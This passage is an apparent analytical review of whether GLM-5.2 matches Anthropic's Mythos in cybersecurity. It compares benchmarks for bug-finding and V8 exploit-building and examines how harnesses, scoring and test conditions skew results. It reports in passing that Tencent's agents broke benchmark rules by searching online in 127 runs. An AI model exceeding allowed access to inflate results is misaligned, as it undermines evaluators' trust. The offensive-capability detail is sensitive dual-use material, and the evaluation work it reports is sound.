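A bigger problem is that the testers ran Mythos through Claude Security, which gives users a list of findings but no direct access to the model. This lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more companies without letting them ask it for exploits. The testers could not give Mythos their prompt, so it searched for every kind of flaw instead of concentrating on IDORs. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists IDOR among more than twenty examples of what the scanner looks for, from memory errors to weak cryptography. The testers asked GLM-5.2 to find only IDORs and gave it a description of the flaw and advice on how to search.

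Semgrep's Mythos score comes from a search for every kind of flaw at once. In July, Semgrep had explained that it tests for one kind at a time because the results of such broad searches vary so much between runs that it is hard to draw statistical conclusions from them.

The scanner also filters what the model finds. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) describes several validation stages that check each finding before a user sees it, because customers wanted fewer false alarms. If Mythos found a real IDOR and a later stage rejected it, the benchmark would count that flaw as missed. The scanner also uses other models for some simpler work, such as listing the contents of a project directory. Mythos 5 may therefore be much better at finding IDORs than its score suggests. The high precision and low recall are what one would expect from a cautious filter.

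In an earlier test, Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (12 June 2026), Opus 4.8 had a recall of 12.2% inside the Claude Security scanner. When Mythos replaced Opus 4.8, recall rose by less than two points. The scanner may affect how many IDORs appear on the final list more than the model does. But Opus 4.8 had a recall of 12.6% in the same June test with just a prompt, so the scanner was not obviously holding it back. Mythos 5 may instead be no better than Opus 4.8 at this task. It is unclear which explanation is correct, because nobody has published a test of Mythos with the prompt alone.

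Semgrep also marked the two models' answers differently. It used fixed rules to decide whether GLM-5.2's reports matched known flaws, but for Mythos it used another language model as a judge, with some help from conventional tools. This can change a score a great deal. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code on 41 endpoints with flaws, it flagged 34 of them, but only 21 of those reports pointed to within five lines of the vulnerable code. A lenient judge might accept all 34, while a strict rule about location would accept 21. If Semgrep's judge was more lenient than its fixed rules, Mythos would have scored even lower under those rules. Semgrep does not say which method was more lenient, only that the choice of matching rule had changed its results enough that it was running the tests again.

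Taken at face value, the August ranking also places Mythos too low to support the June report. Mythos came 15th out of 17 in recall, behind Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If this measured how good Mythos is at finding flaws, a Chinese model would not be unusual in having caught up with it, because nearly every other model would have overtaken it, including some that Anthropic had been selling to the public for months.

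### Why GLM-5.2's score fell

Between June and August GLM-5.2's F1 fell from 39% to 26.8%, although its published weights had not changed. The lower score first appeared in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) on 14 August, and the comparison with Mythos seems to reuse the same run. These are the F1 scores that four models have had at different times:

| Date | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
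|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | – | 21.4% | – | – |
| 22 June | 39% | 28% (with Opus 4.7, in Claude Code) | – | – |
| 22 July | 34.5% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 31.4% |
| 14 August | 26.8% | 23.6% | 36.9% | 48.0% |

Between July and August, GLM-5.2's recall fell from 23.8% to 16.0%, while its precision fell by less than four points. The June post did not give precision and recall separately. If GLM-5.2's precision was also about 85% in June, an F1 of 39% would mean that it found about a quarter of the flaws.

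Chance probably explains part of the fall. Semgrep warned that IDOR results are noisy for every model, and GLM-5.2 was the joint least stable model in the July audit. GLM-5.3's results also varied widely. On 14 August its precision was 81.6% and its recall 13.9%, but the figures published eleven days later were 71.3% and 11.7%. If Semgrep had kept the earlier run, GLM-5.3 would have tied with Mythos on recall and beaten it on precision, and Z.ai's claim about its new model would have looked much stronger.

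The number of runs used for each score is also unclear. The June post mentioned one run. Three weeks later, Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) said the company judges all its benchmarks over ten runs. If the July score is an average of several runs, it is the most reliable of GLM-5.2's three results.

A harder answer key or stricter marking could also have lowered the score. Opus 4.8's score fell more than GLM-5.2's between July and August, which fits that explanation. But Kimi K3 improved over the same weeks and GPT-5.6 Luna gained nearly 17 points, so a change that made the test harder for every model can't be the whole explanation.

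The service that runs a model may also affect its score. Many companies can host an open-weight model, and some compress it to save money. The August table lists GLM-5.2 as running on a service called Fireworks, but the June post did not name a host. In the August table, Kimi K3 has an F1 of 36.9% on Fireworks and 34.0% on another service, a small difference that could be chance.

Semgrep has not explained the decline, and its published numbers are not enough to identify one cause. The 39% score is therefore not a fixed measure of GLM-5.2's ability, and scores from different months can't be reliably compared. Comparisons within the same post are more reliable. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 every time the two appeared together, by 11 points in June, almost nothing in July and about 3 points in August. According to Semgrep, a run in August cost $4.29 with GLM-5.2 and $17.61 with Opus 4.8. A security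 team could therefore scan its code four times with GLM-5.2 for the price of one scan with Opus 4.8, which is useful because GLM-5.2 finds different flaws on different runs.

### How far the results support the June report

Semgrep has a commercial interest in these tests because it sells Semgrep Multimodal, a scanner that directs a model to the parts of a program worth examining. It argues in its benchmark posts that such a harness matters more than the choice of model. Two days after publishing the Mythos score, Semgrep (2026) used the same run to promote its scanner, which had found 63 IDORs that Mythos missed. Its own researchers also decided which flaws count as real. Semgrep benefits if readers conclude that a famous, restricted model is nothing special without the right software around it, and a low score for Mythos encourages that conclusion. However, these interests give it no obvious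 reason to prefer GLM-5.2 to Claude. Semgrep did publish the main weaknesses of the comparison alongside the result, and it kept its own product out of the main tables.

The tests are useful evidence on the Journal's claim about Opus 4.8. The result held up through two more rounds and an audit, although the lead shrank. But it doesn't extend to security work as a whole. CAISI used a broader set of tests and rated GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability below Opus 4.8's.

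The claim about Mythos gets much less support. The reporters could not have relied on a test that came out two months after their story. Even if the conditions had been equal, the August scores would be weak evidence for parity, because the benchmark does not rank models by general strength. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most powerful and Luna the cheapest, yet Semgrep gave Luna an F1 of 48.0% and Sol 37.2%. Opus 4.7 likewise beat its successor, Opus 4.8. A model that equals Mythos on a test like this could still be far behind it at finding memory errors in an operating system, the kind of work that made Mythos Preview famous.

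Finding IDORs also doesn't involve building exploits, which Semgrep's *Mythos* argues is where Mythos made its biggest advance. A fair test of the narrower question of which model finds more flaws would give Mythos 5 the same prompt as GLM-5.2, run both several times on the same list of flaws, and mark their answers in the same way. This would be technically simple but would require direct access to Mythos 5, which Claude Security does not provide.

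## Tests of what instructions and tooling add to a model

The Journal did not say what "further instructions" GLM-5.2 needed to match Mythos. General advice, such as to list every page of the clinic's website that takes a record number and check who may see each record, would also help on other websites. Telling the model to open `show_record` and look for a missing check would leave it little to find on its own.

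Several groups have measured how much instructions and tooling add by changing them while keeping the model the same. The effects are large, but none of these experiments gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos the same instructions and tooling.

### Showing small models the flaws Mythos had found

Within two days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview in April, AISLE published a test of whether small, cheap models could recognise the flaws described in the announcement. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an outsider take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. A function copies a credential from the network into a 128-byte space in memory without checking that it fits, so an attacker can overwrite the adjacent memory by sending one that is too long. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated that function and sent it to eight models, with a note that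 the credential's length comes from the incoming packet. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It involves the numbers that keep track of data in a network connection. When two of them are far enough apart, the comparison between them overflows and gives the wrong result. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of errors. Qwen3 32B, which had found the FreeBSD flaw and correctly rated it critical, rated the OpenBSD code robust. The prompt, quoted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a former penetration tester, also gave the models a strong hint by telling them to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap around.

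A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after developers had fixed it. Fort ran the fixed version through most of the models three times each. GPT-OSS-120b called it safe every time, but three others reported a flaw in every run. Those three had described the original flaw correctly, but apparently they would have reported a flaw whether or not the function had one.

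AISLE acknowledged that the models did not have to search a codebase, and Fort called their performance an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The models also did not build exploits. Instead, Fort asked them how they would fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes through an opening of about 304 bytes. Mythos had split its attack across 15 separate requests. None of the models suggested this, but several proposed other routes, which Fort did not test.

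People who cited the study often left out these limits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that AISLE "was able to replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with smaller public models. But Mythos had found the flaws in an operating system's code, whereas AISLE's models had recognised them in a short excerpt. AISLE also sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model.

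### Taking the hints away

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published ten days after the Mythos announcement, tested five models by giving them the whole file containing each flaw and a short prompt asking them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight attempts but made it the main finding in only one. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 made the right function its main finding twice, and Opus 4.6 usually reached it only after reporting a different bug.

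The researchers then narrowed the task to the single function, and the results improved sharply. With the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 identified all three parts of the flaw in one of eight attempts and two parts in the other seven. With the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described the flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight attempts.

Semgrep nevertheless said that none of the models could find the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". That is fair for the whole-file test but too harsh for the test on the FreeBSD function, where a model got full marks only if it named a particular size limit or calculated the size of the overflow. AISLE would have counted many of the answers that fell short of full marks as successes. The Forum essay goes further and says that the models still mostly failed when given only the function, which is wrong for the FreeBSD flaw.

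Even the whole-file test gave Mythos an advantage. Anthropic had also started Mythos on individual files, which a model had ranked by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, but it let Mythos run the program and test its guesses. Semgrep describes only a short prompt, so its test doesn't show how well Opus 4.6 would have done in Anthropic's harness. Vidoc Security came closer to Anthropic's setup in its replication with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It ran many attempts in parallel inside an open-source coding agent and had a second reviewer filter out weak findings.

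AISLE answered the objection about hints by building a scanner that needed no hints about particular flaws. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a program of about 1,700 lines that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it, then looks for flaws. The findings go through several rounds of sceptical review, in which the model can search the rest of the code. The instructions give general advice focused on memory errors in C and C++ programs, but Fort wrote them knowing what kind of flaw Mythos had found in FreeBSD.

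The reviews clearly improved the results. In the first study, the smallest model wrongly reported a flaw in the fixed FreeBSD function all three times. Inside the scanner, it read the whole file, found the original flaw in two of three runs and never flagged the fixed version in three runs. Across six models, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the fixed code only once.

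Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review, and he checked the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and another was a memory error that had been in the code for about 26 years. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model usage.

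Fort argues that the scanner would also find the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos found if it scanned all the code, because it examines each file separately. That is true of detection, but a reviewer would then have to pick out the report from among hundreds of others. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in the encryption software OpenSSL, and Fort does not claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw. His results make it plausible that GLM-5.2, a far stronger model than GPT-5.4-nano, could find many serious flaws with good tooling, but they do not show whether it would find as many as Mythos.

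### One model in several harnesses

Semgrep's commercial scanner, Semgrep Multimodal, gives a model general help by listing an application's endpoints and directing the model to the relevant code for each. In the June IDOR test, Semgrep reported that Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 53% with the scanner and 28% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 61% with the scanner and 20% without it. GLM-5.2, given only a prompt, scored 39%, well below both models' scores with the scanner.

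Semgrep published no score for GLM-5.2 inside its own harness, and the prompt-only result is a poor predictor of that score. Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than GPT-5.5 in the plainer harnesses but eight points lower in Semgrep's. A harness that finds the relevant code may help a model that is bad at navigating a codebase more than one that can find the right code but misjudges it.

In August, Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses. Its recall, the share of flaws it found, was 6.5 times as high in the best harness as in the worst. Sol found 24.7% of the flaws with just a prompt, and the highest recall from any model in a purpose-built harness was 72.2%. If Sol achieved that 72.2%, its worst recall was about 11%, which is consistent with Semgrep's remark that Sol did worse than Mythos in one of the three harnesses.

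Semgrep concluded that the harness is "a bigger lever than the model", but the difference in its results was small. Without a purpose-built harness, the best model's recall was 5.7 times the worst model's, almost as wide a range as Sol's. Semgrep also designed its harness for this kind of task. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten models on 200 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles that a model solves by obtaining a hidden string, and found that the tools and the choice of model were the two main influences on success.

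### Graphistry's investigation test

The other security test in the June coverage came from Graphistry. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59 tasks, the most of any open-weight model, according to eWeek. Claude Opus solved 35 in Louie.ai, Graphistry's own harness. Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience in security work.

Axios describes the test as one of cybersecurity investigation, which is defensive work and quite different from finding flaws in code. The tasks are probably like those in Graphistry's earlier experiments, which used Boss of the SOC. According to Splunk's *2025 Worldwide BOTS Day* (2025), participants in this contest answer questions about realistic security incidents. They work from logs. After a break-in at the clinic, for example, an investigator might have to use the web server's records to work out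 which account downloaded the patients' files and when. A model could be very good at this and still miss the flaw that let the intruder in.

The Claude result involved both a different model and a different harness, so the seven-task difference can't be used to separate their effects. With 59 tasks, the gap of 12 percentage points has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance could account for much of it. Neither outlet reports that Graphistry's comparison included Mythos.

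Graphistry's work on the Splunk contest is better evidence of what instructions can do. In *Breaking BOTS*, a talk by the company's founder, Meyerovich (2026) reported that Claude answered 56% of the questions with no special prompting. The score rose to 100% when he had Claude fully investigate the incident before it saw any questions. That method would work on an unfamiliar incident, since it reveals nothing about the answers.

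Old contest questions can leak into a model's training data. According to a description of Meyerovich's work for SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing AI systems, leading agents now return correct answers "without ever touching the logs". Some of the improvement in contest scores could therefore come from memorized answers, though a better method of investigation is the more likely explanation when the model stays the same.

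### CyberGym and Tencent's 84.8%

The closest thing to a published number supporting the Journal's sentence comes from CyberGym, a benchmark of about 1,500 old vulnerabilities in real software. Developers found them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. In Level 1, the usual version of the benchmark, a model gets the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw. It must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the fixed one. This is harder than pointing to a suspicious line of code, because the model has to prove that the flaw is real. But the model is told that there is a flaw and roughly what it is, and causing a crash falls far short of taking control of the machine.

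Even the description helps substantially. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on a later Z.ai model, gives the benchmark creators' results for one older model, GPT-4.1, in one harness. GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks at Level 0, which provides the least information, 9.4% at Level 1, and 17.1% at Level 3, which provides the most.

Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 84.8% of the Level 1 tasks inside Atuin, the Chinese technology company's security system. A manager agent in Atuin divides each task among other agents with different specialities, keeps track of failed ideas and sends them back when they drift towards an unrelated crash. The agents can run the vulnerable program and examine it with a debugger. Anthropic had reported 83.1% for Mythos Preview. These are the main scores:

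| Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai, in Claude Code | 23.5% |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, in Claude Code | 43.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai, in Claude Code | 68.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Tencent, in Atuin | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Tencent, in Atuin | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own test | 84.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own test | 83.1% |
| Mythos 5 | Listed in Z.ai's comparison | 83.8% |

Tencent's result could support the claim that GLM-5.2 with good tooling matches Mythos, since a difference of 1.7 points across about 1,500 tasks could easily be chance. But the result came too late for the Journal's report, because it builds on a set of rules that the company corrected on 2 July.

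The correction concerned GLM-5.1. In the first test, which scored 85.1%, Tencent let its agents use feedback from the benchmark's server about the fixed version of the program. After talking to CyberGym's team, Tencent replaced that feedback with an internal reviewer, and the score fell to 84.0%. The agents had also broken the rules by looking things up online in 127 runs, which Tencent threw out and repeated. Tencent blocked almost all internet access for GLM-5.2, so the newer result is more reliable.

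Tencent credits its system, Atuin, with the 15.3 points between GLM-5.1's two scores. Atuin probably accounts for most of that difference, but Z.ai ran the Claude Code version, and the two companies may have allowed different amounts of time and computing. Tencent gives no cost per task, and a system in which several agents write and review many attempts is likely to use far more computing than a single agent. The table also shows that the model itself matters. In the same harness, Z.ai's models improved by 45 points from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.1, about three times the gain Tencent credits to Atuin.

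Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 in Atuin raised the score by only 0.8 points, even though GLM-5.2 was a considerably better coding model. Nearly every recent score in the table is between 83% and 85%. The most likely reason is that scores have almost reached the benchmark's ceiling, and the remaining tasks are exceptionally hard or flawed. If so, Mythos in Atuin might also score about 85%, and the tie would reflect CyberGym's ceiling more than the models' relative ability.

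The same caution applies to GLM-5.3, which Axios says Z.ai trained specifically on security tasks. noze found that its 84.5% score is Z.ai's own figure and was not on the benchmark's public leaderboard on 18 August. Accounts differ on which Anthropic model it beat. Axios names Fable 5, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives Mythos 5's score as 83.8%. This matters because Fable 5's classifiers would interfere with a test like this. Z.ai probably did not have access to Mythos 5 and may have used a score that Anthropic published.

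### When a weaker model with better tooling counts as a match

A hospital worried about attackers has good reason to assess GLM-5.2 and its tooling together, because a flaw they find in the patient database is equally dangerous whether the skill was in the model or the harness. For this purpose, GLM-5.2 would match Mythos if it found as many serious flaws in code nobody had examined, with a manageable number of false alarms and at a cost attackers could afford. Its instructions would also have to be ones someone could write before knowing what the flaw was. AISLE's OpenBSD prompt does not meet that condition. Atuin's general tools do, but CyberGym supplies a description of every flaw, which an attacker searching new code would not have.

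The Journal's headline made a different claim, that China had matched Anthropic, and testing that claim requires giving both models the same instructions and tools. Otherwise any company could appear to catch up with a rival by building a better harness, which the rival's customers could also build. Elastic, which sells security software, keeps the agent, tools, data and prompts the same when it tests models for investigating incidents. It changes only the model. Giving both models the same help would not necessarily preserve the gap between them or close it. Semgrep's harness added 41 points to GPT-5.5's score and 25 to Opus 4.8's, so Mythos could gain more or less than GLM-5.2.

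Companies in Project Glasswing praised Mythos's ability to find flaws, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that earlier models might have found some of them too, so the praise doesn't necessarily indicate a huge jump in detection. A test by the security company XBOW is more informative. Mythos did substantially better than GPT-5.5 when both had to look for flaws in websites by reading the code alone, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

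The best evidence on GLM-5.2 under equal conditions comes from government testers at AISI. They gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, with the same token limit, and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when Semgrep gave it the whole file.

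## Tests of turning flaws into working exploits

Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was a main reason Anthropic restricted it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in internal testing, the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. In July, CAISI gave Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 the same exploit-building tasks, and Mythos Preview's score was more than two and a half times as high.

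### What set Mythos Preview apart

Anthropic's best-known evidence comes from an experiment with the Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and the browser's developers had since fixed them. Anthropic then tested how often a model could turn those flaws into working exploits. The company's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

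Both models started from known flaws, so the difference was in how well they exploited them. But 181 is a count of successful attempts, and a few flaws could account for many of them. The conditions were also easier than those an attacker would face. Cheng and colleagues later wrote that the strongest models from February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, could barely develop exploits even in simulations with most defences switched off.

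Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked whether the jump also appeared in other tests. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was about seven months ahead, reaching a level the trend would have predicted for about November. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and some of the underlying scores came from Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

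Epoch AI found two reasons why many people had thought GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal. Some testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. And scores on several older benchmarks, including CyberGym, were too close to the maximum to show the difference.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a far better model, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching.

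Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has some of the most heavily audited code in the world, and its developers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools.

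Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in detection was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, although the curl reports are not a good example of fewer false alarms. Skill at building exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how much damage it could do.

The Journal's reporters had therefore compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos on the skill for which Mythos's lead was least certain. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder and chief technology officer, made much the same point to SC Media after the export controls ended. His company's test had started much of the excitement about GLM-5.2, but he said that detection "was never the party trick". He thought Mythos was distinguished by its ability to turn a hunch into a working, verified exploit at scale, and said "nothing open-weight is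 close to that". Semgrep had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, so Dennison could draw on more than Anthropic's announcements, but he gave SC Media no test results for exploits.

### How ExploitBench measures an exploit

Until May, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview properly. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University then published ExploitBench, which CAISI later used to compare Mythos Preview with GLM-5.2. The benchmark consists of 41 flaws, all now fixed, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and many other programs.

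For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that still contains it, along with the patch that fixed it. The patch shows which code was wrong, so the model's task is to build the most powerful exploit it can from a known flaw.

Suppose a receptionist at the clinic opens a malicious web page in an out-of-date copy of Chrome. A weak exploit would crash the browser tab, which does little harm. A complete one would let the attacker run any code they like inside V8, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over the whole tab. ExploitBench grades exploits on 16 capabilities, and the model captures a "flag" for each one it demonstrates. The lowest flags are for reaching the faulty code and causing a crash. Higher ones are for reading and changing memory, first inside V8's sandbox (a walled-off area meant to contain such attacks) and then outside it. The highest is for arbitrary code execution.

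A program awards the flags, so the scores don't depend on a person's or another model's judgment. For the lower flags, it checks that the exploit has a different effect on the fixed version of V8. For the higher flags, it runs the exploit several times with a different memory layout each time, so the exploit can't pass by relying on an address that happened to be right once.

In May, Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark and sent the full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of the sandbox. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, with six attempts at each. No other model did so in the standard harness. One did on two flaws with a proprietary harness, which suggests that better tooling can help with exploits too, though a large gap remained.

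Public exploits already existed for some of these flaws, so a model could have remembered them from training. One of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain that way. It worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed the model's approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information on the technique.

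A benchmark with 41 flaws in one program could also misrepresent a model's general ability. ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions, covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. With two hours per flaw and the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. It outperformed Opus 4.6 in all three groups of software. Anthropic ran the trials of both models and some of its researchers contributed to the benchmark, so these figures are less independent than CAISI's. They also predate GLM-5.2.

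### CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, about three weeks after the Journal's story. It used two current cybersecurity benchmarks. One was ExploitBench. The other was CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. A challenge counts only if the model solves it completely, whereas ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. These are the scores from CAISI:

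| Model | ExploitBench (share of flags captured) | CTF-Archive (share of challenges solved) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 captured an average of 3.4 of the 16 flags per flaw and Mythos Preview captured 9.2, a gap of 36 percentage points. CAISI gives standard errors of about one percentage point for these scores. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because a model that gets far with one flaw collects many flags at once, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain.

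The gap in flags probably understates the practical difference, because the lowest flags are the easiest to get and an attacker who wants to take over the receptionist's browser needs the highest. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does not say how many complete exploits the model built, but in July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Since GLM-5.2 captured fewer flags than Kimi K3, it probably built few complete exploits, if any.

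The Kimi K3 assessment puts GLM-5.2's score at 24% instead of 21.4%, without explaining the change. Either score is less than half of Mythos Preview's.

GLM-5.2 did better on CTF-Archive, where it solved about 112 challenges and Mythos Preview solved about 187. These challenges can require many kinds of security skill, but they are designed to be solvable, while a flaw in V8 is an accident and may not be easy to exploit. Mythos Preview had no clear lead over the other American models here. GPT-5.5 solved about 14 more challenges, a difference that could be due to chance.

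Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks, although GLM-5.2 had scored higher in Semgrep's test of finding missing ownership checks. These results are compatible because exploiting V8, unlike finding missing checks, requires precise control over how a program uses memory and many attempts to run, debug and revise an attack. CAISI's results refute the headline, because "cybersecurity" includes exploits. They leave open the Journal's narrower claim about finding bugs, since neither benchmark measures how well a model searches a large codebase for flaws.

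### CAISI's ability scale

CAISI also combines its results into a single measure of cyber ability, using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method rates a student who correctly answers many questions that most others got wrong as more able than one who correctly answers the same number of easy questions. It estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the full table of which students got which questions right.

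CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it.

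For its charts, CAISI scales the ratings so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has even odds (1 to 1) of solving a challenge, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it should succeed 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. The same lead adds fewer percentage points on a very hard task. Odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, which raises the chance of success from 1% to about 9%.

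On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2's odds of solving a challenge were about 0.65 to 1 and Mythos Preview's were about 1.9 to 1, almost three times as high. If all the challenges were equally difficult, Mythos Preview would lead by about 190 rating points. CAISI's actual ratings also account for differences in difficulty and results from two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

On this scale, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 and significantly behind the strongest closed American models. Opus 4.6 had built two Firefox exploits, compared with 181 for Mythos Preview.

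A single rating can hide differences between kinds of security work. The formula assumes that a model with more ability is more likely to succeed at every task, but CAISI's own results don't fit that perfectly. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive and much lower on ExploitBench. A model that was excellent at detection and poor at exploitation would get one number somewhere in between. The separate benchmark scores are therefore more informative for the June report.

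### Whom the test conditions favoured

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on servers it rented, but it had to use the American models through cloud services. It chose a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter with 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. Compression can make a model slightly worse, so CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, on science and mathematics questions, and got matching results. This check does not completely rule out a disadvantage for GLM-5.2, because a small error is more likely to matter in a task with hundreds of steps than in a single question. CAISI otherwise used the settings Z.ai recommends, with reasoning at its maximum.

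For the American models, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards, the filters and other controls that a provider runs around a model. This raised their scores above what an ordinary customer would get, because the filters would have blocked some of the work. That was the right choice for measuring what the models can do, but it makes the table a poor guide to what a criminal who bought access could do with each of them. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's separate trial on ten ExploitBench tasks, so its low score probably reflects a lack of ability.

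The budgets were the same for every model. On ExploitBench, each model could send up to 300 messages per task, and CAISI used a feature that encourages a model to keep going if it stops too early. A limit on messages favours models that do more in each message, even if those messages are longer or more expensive.

On CTF-Archive, the limit was a million "weighted" tokens. Text the model writes counts in full. New text it reads counts at 23%, and everything it reads, including the earlier conversation it rereads at each step, counts at a further 2%. These weights roughly follow how providers charge for tokens, but they ignore price differences between models. Mythos Preview costs about 28 times as much as GLM-5.2 per output token, so GLM-5.2 could have made many more attempts at each challenge if the test had equalized spending instead of tokens.

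That would probably have narrowed the gap on CTF-Archive. Dennison told SC Media that a cheap model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once, and for an attacker one success in ten attempts may be enough. It would help less on ExploitBench if GLM-5.2 almost never escapes the sandbox, because extra attempts add little when a model can't do the task. Nobody has published a test of the two models with equal spending.

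CAISI also gave the models the same general-purpose harness, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. A specialist harness like Tencent's might have raised GLM-5.2's scores, but it might also have raised Mythos Preview's.

Some of these choices may have lowered GLM-5.2's score by a few points, but they would need an unusually large effect to close a 36-point gap, particularly since GLM-5.2 later scored just 24.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own test.

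### GLM-5.3 and the catch-up in August

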